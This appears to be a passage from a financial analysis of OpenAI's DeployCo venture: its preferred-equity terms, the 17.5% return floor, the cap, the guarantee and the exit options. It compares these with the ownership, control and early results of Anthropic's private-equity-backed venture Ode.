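Three days before the launch, Anuj Ranjan, chief executive of Brookfield Business Corporation, confirmed to analysts that Brookfield had signed an agreement to invest $500 million in DeployCo. About $150 million of that was to come from his company, a listed part of the group that owns industrial and service businesses. On the company's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call and webcast* (2026), he called the stake "a preferred instrument" with a minimum return "in the high teens", which is consistent with 17.5%. In July, after the deal had closed,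 the finance chief, Jaspreet Dehl, used the company's *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026) to describe "a guaranteed return within our targeted range".

The evidence for board seats is weaker. Vinn and Hu's sources expected only the lead partners to get them, while many other firms would take smaller stakes without a seat. The trade publication Capacity lists "board seats for PE investors" among DeployCo's terms but gives no source. When an analyst asked Ranjan what influence Brookfield would have, he answered that it had "standard minority governance". For a co-lead investor that could well include a seat, but he didn't mention one, and Brookfield's $500 million is only about 3.6% of a $14 billion company.

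| Term | In the March offer | Around and after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equity | Yes | Yes; an investor confirmed it on the record |
| Minimum return | 17.5% | 17.5% a year for five years; an investor confirmed "high teens" on the record |
| Payment ahead of the other partners | Yes | No new report, though preferred equity implies it |
| Cap on profits | Not mentioned | Yes, in one report without a source |
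| Early access to models | Yes | Yes; an investor confirmed it on the record |
| Board seats | For lead partners only | For private equity investors, in one report without a source |

### What 17.5% a year adds up to

Nobody has reported whether the return compounds. If it doesn't, the investors earn 17.5% of their original $4 billion each year:

$4 billion × 0.175 × 5 = $3.5 billion.

If each year's unpaid return itself earns 17.5% from then on, the total is

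$4 billion × 1.175⁵ − $4 billion = $4.96 billion.

Including their original money, the investors would be due $7.5 billion or $8.96 billion after five years.

Brookfield's remarks make the lower figure unlikely, at least if the investors are paid only at the end. Growing $4 billion to $7.5 billion over five years is a return of only 13.4% a year. Ranjan said Brookfield would earn more than its 15% target, and private equity firms normally state such targets as compound annual rates. DeployCo could also provide a 17.5% return by paying the investors $700 million in cash every year, but over five years that would return most of the money it raised to hire engineers and buy companies. The best guess is a compounding return paid at the end, which makes $8.96 billion the more useful figure.

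DeployCo would have trouble making a profit of $700 million a year from consulting alone. One of its investors, the French firm Capgemini, had an operating margin of 12.5% in the first half of 2026, according to Capgemini's *Interim Financial Report* (2026). At that margin, DeployCo would need annual revenue of $5.6 billion. Capgemini took in €12.1 billion in those six months with about 418,000 employees, while DeployCo had hundreds of engineers.

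DeployCo may earn better margins than Capgemini, since it also expects income from products. The investors don't depend on annual profits if someone eventually buys their stakes at a high enough price.

### When the floor matters

Preferred equity often comes with a right to convert into ordinary shares. An investor who converts exchanges the fixed claim for a percentage of the company. Nobody has reported such a right at DeployCo, but Ranjan said Brookfield was "retaining meaningful upside", so the investors must have some way to share in a big success.

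Suppose they can convert into 4/14 of DeployCo after five years, the fraction that $4 billion would have bought at equal prices. Suppose also that they all decide together, and that DeployCo has no debt, has issued no further shares and has paid nothing out. If V is DeployCo's value at that point, they gain by converting only when

V × 4/14 > $7.5 billion, so V > $26.25 billion, if the return is simple, or

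V × 4/14 > $8.96 billion, so V > $31.4 billion, if it compounds.

The $31.4 billion is the $14 billion post-money valuation growing at 17.5% a year. The floor therefore matters unless the whole company grows that fast, including the part of its value that began as cash and was spent on salaries. Issuing new shares in the meantime would raise the threshold. If the $10 billion valuation already included the new money, the investors' share would be 40% and the threshold would fall to $22.4 billion.

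The table uses the compounding return and assumes that only DeployCo's own assets stand behind it.

| DeployCo's value after five years | Investors' part if they held ordinary shares | Investors' part with the floor | Left for OpenAI and other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1.4 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $14 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| $20 billion | $5.7 billion | $9 billion | $11 billion |
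| $31.4 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion | $22.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $14.3 billion | $14.3 billion | $35.7 billion |

If DeployCo were still worth its launch value of $14 billion after five years, the floor would move about $5 billion from the ordinary owners to the outside investors. OpenAI might then own 71% of the shares but have a claim on at most 36% of the value.

A cap would favour OpenAI if DeployCo became very valuable. Axios gave no figure for the cap, but if the investors could receive at most three times their money, or $12 billion, their return would be limited to 24.6% a year. They would reach that limit when DeployCo was worth $42 billion. The cap would cost them $2.3 billion at a value of $50 billion and $16.6 billion at $100 billion, and that money would go to OpenAI and any other ordinary owners. The private equity firms would therefore receive an unusually small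 share of a spectacular success, contrary to The Next Web's argument that they would capture an unusually large one.

The lower the cap, the more the stake resembles a loan. With a cap of 20% a year, the investors' return would depend on DeployCo's success only if the company was worth between $31.4 billion and $34.8 billion. The Next Web described the stake as a "capped, fixed-yield instrument", but Ranjan spoke of "some pretty dramatic upside", and the Financial Times' source called 17.5% a floor and expected the return to be "much higher". Unless both were overselling the deal, the cap is well above the floor.

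The investors may also be able to share in the company's growth without converting their stake. Holders of "participating" preferred equity receive their fixed return first and then a share of whatever is left, often up to a cap. On those terms, the investors in a $14 billion company would get the $8.96 billion floor plus 4/14 of the remaining $5 billion, or about $10.4 billion in total. They would profit from any growth above $9 billion, so OpenAI would have more reason to insist on a cap.

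### Who pays if DeployCo falls short

The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI "had guaranteed" the return, and The Next Web concluded that OpenAI is "on the hook for the floor". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI has to pay whatever DeployCo can't. But investors also call a return guaranteed when a company owes it to them before its other owners get anything, in which case they can receive no more than the company's assets are worth.

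If DeployCo is worth $5 billion after five years and only its own assets back the floor, the investors take all $5 billion, a return of 4.6% a year, and OpenAI loses its whole stake. If OpenAI has promised to cover the shortfall, it also owes them $3.96 billion. If DeployCo is worthless, the investors lose their $4 billion unless OpenAI has made that promise, in which case it owes them $8.96 billion. That is about 0.7% of OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, so OpenAI could probably pay it today.

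Brookfield's executives have not made clear whether OpenAI backs the return. In May, Ranjan said the preferred instrument meant that Brookfield was "quite well covered" against losses, which sounds like a priority claim on DeployCo's assets rather than a promise by OpenAI. Dehl's "guaranteed return" in July was stronger, though she didn't name the guarantor. A months-old consultancy can hardly guarantee 17.5% a year by itself, and the finance chief of a listed company would be careless to call the return guaranteed if nobody else backed it. Together with the Financial Times' wording, this makes it more likely than not that OpenAI has some obligation, perhaps to buy the investors out at the floor price.

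If the investors depend on DeployCo alone for payment, their seniority has limits. Vinn and Hu's sources described it as seniority over the other partners, and creditors still rank ahead of every owner. OpenAI could be one of those creditors if DeployCo owed it money for using its models. Delaware law also generally forbids an LLC from paying its owners when its debts exceed its assets.

The OpenAI shares inside DeployCo could cover part of a shortfall. This is an inference, since no source describes them as security for the floor, but preferred investors can claim DeployCo's assets, including any OpenAI shares it still holds, before OpenAI gets anything back. At their estimated November value of $730 million, the shares would cover about 8% of the $8.96 billion, or 18% of the money the investors put in.

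This protection would be weakest when the investors needed it most. DeployCo's engineers install OpenAI's models, so whatever hurts OpenAI will probably hurt DeployCo too. If OpenAI's valuation fell to half its March level, the shares would be worth $250 million, less than 3% of the floor. A direct promise from OpenAI would hold up somewhat better, since a company has to pay its debts before its shareholders get anything, but the promise would also become less reliable as OpenAI weakened. TPG is especially exposed because it also owns OpenAI shares directly.

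The outside investors may therefore be safer if DeployCo spends the shares. A consultancy that DeployCo buys with the shares could keep much of its value in a bad year for OpenAI, provided its engineers could also work with other companies' models.

### How the investors could get out

The Financial Times' source described the investors' money as "patient capital, locked up for five years". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which represented Advent among others, called DeployCo a "multi-year committed partnership" without saying how many years. Neither explained what happens when the five-year period ends, around spring 2031.

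TPG's other deals suggest that the outside investors may receive a pre-agreed exit in place of control. On TPG's August call, *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026), Winkelried said that the DeployCo investment drew on TPG's experience in "structuring corporate partnerships", and that three of its investment strategies had taken part, including one called Hybrid Solutions. Sisitsky said on the same call that the corporate partner usually ends up taking over the business in such partnerships. As examples, he cited Google's takeover of the energy developer Intersect Power and the drug distributor Cencora's takeover of the cancer-care company OneOncology. The original agreements had provided for both exits.

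OpenAI would also be the natural buyer of DeployCo, though Sisitsky wasn't talking about that company. A stock-market listing or a sale to someone else would be difficult because DeployCo depends on OpenAI's models and OpenAI controls it. A buyout at the floor price would cost OpenAI $8.96 billion and give it full ownership. If OpenAI has only an option to buy, it will use it when DeployCo has done well, whereas an obligation to buy would have the same effect as the guarantee.

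Investors could transfer part of their stakes at the start. Brookfield Business Corporation ended up with $100 million instead of $150 million because, Dehl explained, it had sold some of its commitment to institutional partners, whose demand was "very strong".

### Early access to models and engineers

Dehl also said that the "bigger reason" for the investment was strategic, not financial. Brookfield got the same strategic benefit from $100 million as from $150 million. In May, Ranjan had described that benefit as access to leading technology "at very early stages" and to the people who can install it in Brookfield's more than 300 operating companies.

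Nobody has reported how early the access to models is. A few weeks' head start would be worth little to a battery maker or a mortgage insurer, two of the businesses Brookfield owns. Priority access to the engineers is probably worth more. Sisitsky spoke of a "tremendous disconnect" between supply and demand for them. OpenAI's in-house teams usually place one to five engineers with a client for months or even years, according to 赵. If DeployCo has 500 engineers and works the same way, with three per client, it can serve about 170 clients at once, while its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

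Some partners seem to have bargained for preferential access. Bain & Company (2026) announced that its private equity clients and their portfolio companies would have priority access to joint projects with DeployCo. Capgemini expects "closer access" to OpenAI's research, product development and deployment expertise.

For Capgemini, access was almost certainly the main attraction, because its stake looks small. Its half-year accounts don't name DeployCo, but they show that its shares in companies it does not consolidate rose by €91 million, partly through purchases, and that its miscellaneous commitments rose by €93 million. If DeployCo explained both increases, Capgemini would have paid or promised about €184 million, though the sum could be somewhat larger if sales of other holdings offset some purchases. Capgemini expects to spend about €700 million on restructuring over 2026 and 2027,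 partly because of AI. A DeployCo stake is a cheap way to stay close to a company that may take some of its business.

The deal appears to give OpenAI introductions to the investors' portfolio companies without obliging the investors to use its products. The Next Web wrote that the private equity firms had agreed to offer their portfolio companies as a "captive" customer base. But when an analyst asked Ranjan whether the deal limited Brookfield's ability to invest in deploying other AI models, he said it did not, and that Brookfield's companies would use whatever tool was best. Other investors may have accepted stricter terms, but Brookfield is one of the three co-leads.

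### How expensive the money is

Om Malik, a technology writer, saw the offer as a sign of distress. In *More Magic Math from OpenAI?*, published on om.co the day of the Reuters report, he argued that no healthy business needs to offer such terms. He thought OpenAI needed cash and that private equity was "the last large pool of capital it can tap". He pointed out that only about $25 billion of the $110 billion OpenAI had announced in February was near-term committed money. He acknowledged that he might be "completely off base".

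There are good reasons for his suspicion. According to Vinn and Hu, the 17.5% was well above what preferred equity usually pays. Capgemini sold seven-year bonds with a 3.875% coupon in the month DeployCo launched. An established company's bonds carry far less risk than a stake in a start-up, but if OpenAI guarantees the floor, the investors are largely taking OpenAI's risk, and 17.5% is a very high rate for that. The investors' claim more than doubles in five years whether or not clients pay for the engineers. If private equity firms had believed in the $10 billion valuation, they could have bought ordinary shares at that price and kept all of their upside.

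Malik's explanation, that OpenAI urgently needed cash, fits the facts less well. Eight days after he wrote, OpenAI closed a funding round more than 20 times the size of DeployCo's, even excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. OpenAI could also have borrowed the $4 billion through its unused credit line, almost certainly at a much lower rate.

Malik also wrote that the venture shifts the cost of the engineers onto private equity firms that think they are buying access. That can be true only if the minimum return depends on DeployCo's own assets. If OpenAI guarantees the return, the firms advance the money for the engineers, and OpenAI eventually repays it plus 17.5% a year.

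The case for the terms starts with what OpenAI gets besides cash. Unlike bank lenders, the investors own hundreds of companies that might become customers. Bank lenders can also demand repayment on a schedule, whereas DeployCo has five years to build its business before the investors' money falls due, if the reported lock-up is right. If OpenAI bears the full $700 million a year, each of the 2,000 or so businesses its partners sponsor would have to bring in an extra $350,000 a year of gross profit from OpenAI's models to cover it. If only a tenth of them became customers, each would have to bring in $3.5 million, which is ambitious but not absurd for large companies that put AI into their main operations.

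The money also looks cheaper than selling more of OpenAI's own shares. If OpenAI had raised the $4 billion by selling shares at the March price, the buyers would have gained about $1.8 billion by November at the estimated share price, at the expense of existing owners. The return floor had added only about $340 million in the six months since DeployCo's launch. If OpenAI's management expects its shares to rise by more than 17.5% a year, paying 17.5% is better than selling them. But the floor keeps growing even if the share price falls, which is when OpenAI would least want to pay it.

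The terms probably reflect investors' doubts about DeployCo more than OpenAI's need for cash. The private equity firms were paying for a business that had almost no track record and was controlled by OpenAI, at a valuation OpenAI had largely set. Brookfield normally aims for returns of 15% to 20%, so the return floor turned a risky investment into one with an ordinary return for the firm.

Thoma Bravo declined to invest. Orlando Bravo's doubts about long-term profits are puzzling if the firm was offered the 17.5% floor, since a reliable floor should make those profits matter much less. The firm may have decided before OpenAI improved its offer, or it may not have trusted the floor. Five years is also a long commitment for a firm that can buy software companies outright, and Vinn and Hu's sources listed flexibility among the reasons for declining. It is unclear from their reporting which of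 these explains the decision.

The investors who saw no need to pay for access to OpenAI also doubted that a joint venture would bring in more revenue. They thought any real gain would depend on board seats or other terms that only lead partners could get. Brookfield's experience partly supports their view. By the end of July, Ranjan could point to a good working relationship and to meetings between DeployCo and Brookfield's companies, but he cited no savings from DeployCo itself.

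## How Anthropic's comparable venture divides money and control

Anthropic found private equity partners for a similar business, apparently without promising them a minimum return. The venture, Ode with Anthropic (Ode), started with about $1.5 billion. Anthropic contributed roughly a fifth of that, so its partners can probably outvote it.

### The partners and their money

Anthropic announced the venture on 4 May 2026, the same day news broke that OpenAI had raised $4 billion for DeployCo (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The founding partners are the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are each investing around $300 million and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). That leaves about $450 million of the $1.5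 billion for the other backers, which include Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, GIC and Sequoia Capital, according to a joint press release from Anthropic and its partners (Anthropic, 2026).

Some of these investors have other reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Blackstone's funds bought Anthropic shares later in May, in a round that valued the company at $965 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the funds. Goldman Sachs is one of the banks managing Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Goldman is also a founding partner of DeployCo, so at least one investor accepted both sets of terms.

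Ode does much the same work as DeployCo, but with Anthropic's model Claude and mainly for mid-sized companies. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own engineers work alongside Ode's. Ode grew partly out of Fractional AI, a start-up founded in 2024 and sold in May for an undisclosed price. The venture launched as Ode in July.

### How much of Ode Anthropic owns and controls

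Anthropic probably paid in cash. Small's article describes all the partners as "investing", without distinguishing Anthropic's contribution from the others, and there are no reports of Anthropic shares going into Ode. Anthropic could easily afford it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, based on the company's stock-market filing. At that rate, $300 million is less than two days' revenue.

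If all the partners paid the same price per share, the reported sums give these stakes:

| Partner | Investment | Part of Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $300 million | 20% |
| Blackstone | $300 million | 20% |
| Hellman & Friedman | $300 million | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | $150 million | 10% |
| Other backers | about $450 million | 30% |

The real percentages could be lower if staff or Fractional AI's founders also own shares, or different if Anthropic received extra shares for its technology.

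If each share carried one vote, Anthropic would need other backers' support to win any vote. Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs would together hold half the votes and could overrule Anthropic with the support of one more backer. To control Ode alone with a 20% stake, Anthropic would need more than four votes per share if all other shares carried one.

The press release called the new firm a "standalone entity", whereas OpenAI described DeployCo as majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI. The choice of managers also suggests that Ode is more independent. Fractional AI's co-founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, run Ode as chief executive and chief technology officer, while DeployCo's first leaders came from OpenAI. Neither fact proves that Anthropic lacks control, because a standalone company can still give one owner special votes or vetoes.

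Anthropic's own governance separates votes from ownership. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its listing, its co-founders' company will receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions that go to stockholders, but no claim on profits. A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. These arrangements determine who directs Anthropic's votes in Ode, but they don't give Anthropic any more of them.

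*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes fourteen material contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, and none appears to concern Ode. They cover matters as minor as office leases and donation matching. A company has to file contracts outside its ordinary business if they are material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. Anthropic most likely considered its agreement with the Ode partners too small to qualify, which is plausible for a $300 million investment by a company of its size.

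A 20% stake would usually keep Ode's costs out of Anthropic's operating results. Under US accounting rules, an owner with 20% to 50% of the votes is presumed to have significant influence but not control, so Anthropic would normally use the equity method. If Ode lost $500 million in a year, Anthropic would report about $100 million on a single line. Anthropic would have to consolidate Ode only if the contracts gave it control in some other way, whereas OpenAI probably must consolidate DeployCo. Anthropic's own costs would still include the salaries of the engineers it sends to Ode, unless Ode reimbursed it.

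Anthropic's smaller stake gives it a stronger motive to overcharge Ode for its models. If Anthropic charged Ode $100 million more a year, it would come out $80 million ahead. OpenAI would gain $29 million by doing the same at DeployCo, if the owners there shared profits in proportion to their stakes. But Ode's partners may have enough votes to reject a bad contract. Those votes would protect them less if Ode could not easily replace Claude and Anthropic's engineers, because Anthropic could then get its way by threatening to withdraw them.

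### The two ventures compared

| | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's contribution | Reportedly $500 million of OpenAI shares, with an option to add $1 billion; engineers on loan | About $300 million, probably in cash; engineers working alongside Ode's |
| Outside money | About $4 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Type of stake | Preferred equity | Probably common equity |
| Promised return | Reportedly 17.5% a year for five years | None in the March offer |
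| Cap on outside investors' profits | Yes, in one report; amount not disclosed | None reported |
| Who controls it | OpenAI, with a majority and reportedly super-voting shares | Not confirmed; outside investors probably hold about 80% |
| How it pays for purchases | Can use cash or OpenAI shares; actual payments not disclosed | Probably cash; price of Fractional AI not disclosed |

Ode's partners may hold common equity, meaning ordinary shares. The evidence is Vinn and Hu's report in March that Anthropic was not guaranteeing private equity firms a minimum return, which does not prove it. Investors in start-ups often hold preferred shares, which return their original money first if the company is sold but don't promise a profit, and Ode's partners could have something similar. The terms could also have changed between March and May.

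Ode is at a disadvantage with sellers who want shares in an AI company. It could offer them its own shares, but it has not been reported to hold any Anthropic shares it could offer. This will matter less if Anthropic goes public, because sellers who receive cash can then buy Anthropic shares on the stock exchange.

### What DeployCo's investors got for giving up control

The terms in the table suggest that DeployCo's investors gave up control partly in return for protection, while Ode's partners kept their votes and accepted the risk. The two groups also appear to have paid different prices relative to the assets behind their shares. DeployCo's identifiable assets at the start were about $4.5 billion in cash and OpenAI shares, less than a third of its $14 billion valuation. If the outside investors' 4/14 stake had been in ordinary shares, each $100 they paid would have bought a claim on only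 $32 of those assets. Ode's partners apparently paid the same price as Anthropic, so each $100 bought a claim on about $100 of cash.

Much of the protection in DeployCo's terms therefore makes up for its high valuation. The table shows what an investor's $100 would be worth after five years if both ventures created the same value per dollar of cash received. It assumes that Ode's partners hold common equity, that DeployCo's return compounds, and that DeployCo's investors can convert to ordinary shares. It leaves out the cap, later share issues and debt.

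| Venture's value per $1 of cash received | $100 in Ode | $100 in DeployCo, if only DeployCo backs the floor | $100 in DeployCo, if OpenAI backs the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 | $50 | $224 |
| $1.00 | $100 | $100 | $224 |
| $2.24 | $224 | $224 | $224 |
| $5.00 | $500 | $224 | $224 |
| $10.00 | $1,000 | $286 | $286 |

If only DeployCo's assets back the return floor, its investors do no better than Ode's in any row, and much worse if the business succeeds. Being paid first doesn't help if the company can't pay them in full, because OpenAI contributed few assets that could absorb the loss. In that case, they would have given up control and most of the gains for protection that Ode's partners have without a special class of shares. If OpenAI also backs the floor, an investor in a failed DeployCo would more than double its money, while an investor in a failed Ode could lose nearly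 everything.

The comparison is unfair to DeployCo if OpenAI also gave it a valuable licence to OpenAI's models, because that licence could let DeployCo create much more value per dollar than Ode.

Anthropic's borrowing gives some idea of what OpenAI's full backing would be worth. In March the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as rent for equipment. Rijo reported that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. At that rate $4 billion would grow to $6.2 billion in five years, compared with $9 billion under DeployCo's floor. Broadcom may have accepted a low rate because it also profits from the chips, and Anthropic's debt is not directly comparable to OpenAI's. But a gap of about $2.7 billion is hard to explain by those differences alone. Either OpenAI paid a great deal for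 its partners' introductions to clients, or its backing is weaker than a full guarantee.

Ode's partners could perhaps protect their investment by voting to replace the managers or stop an expensive purchase before the money was gone, if enough of them agreed. DeployCo's investors mostly have to wait and see whether they get paid. Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman buy and run companies for a living, so they may value voting power more than a typical investor would.

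### Results so far

Ode had several dozen clients by November, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). Le Fil IA is a French news site that uses AI agents to write its articles, and this one is apparently a summary of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Most clients pay a fixed fee for a custom AI tool, which they own and may resell without paying Ode a royalty. Fewer than 10% of clients pay performance bonuses, and Ode wants to increase that proportion.

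One client is LogicGate, which sells risk and regulatory compliance software. Ode built it an AI agent for a fixed fee of a few million dollars, and the agent cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less. LogicGate owns the agent and is selling it to other companies, so any profit from those sales goes to LogicGate. DeployCo, by contrast, expects to co-own some of the products it creates.

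Fixed fees make it hard to earn a high return on $1.5 billion. At Capgemini's operating margin of 12.5%, a $3 million project earns $375,000 in profit. Ode would need about 700 such projects a year to earn 17.5% on its capital, the rate DeployCo reportedly promised. This helps explain why Ode wants performance bonuses, since its partners have no guaranteed minimum return and depend on the business becoming very profitable.

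| | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hundreds of engineers (July) | Not reported |
| Clients | Still choosing its first clients (late July); Conservice named as a client (4 August) | Several dozen (November) |
| Consultancies joining it | Tomoro (announced in May), Northslope (announced in July) | Fractional AI (May), Casper Studios (August) |
| Revenue | Not reported | Not reported |

Ode's acquisition of Casper Studios was its first since the July launch, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. PYMNTS also covered the acquisition in *Anthropic-Backed Ode Acquires Casper Studios to Expand Corporate AI Deployments* (2026).

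Ode's longer client list is weak evidence that its structure works better. The count is more than three months newer than DeployCo's and may include clients that Fractional AI already had. Ode is also aiming at mid-sized companies, while DeployCo planned to start with businesses that had worked with OpenAI for a long time, 赵 reported. OpenAI is putting $150 million into a network of consulting firms that will help sell and install its tools, so some work may go to those firms instead of DeployCo.

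Even with comparable figures, looking at only two companies could not separate the effect of the terms from the strength of the AI company behind each. By August Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue. If businesses were already keen to use Claude, that could explain why private equity firms invested in Ode without a guarantee and why Ode found clients quickly. OpenAI might have needed to offer a guarantee because investors expected DeployCo to have a harder time. DeployCo could then do worse than Ode even if its terms were the best OpenAI could have chosen.
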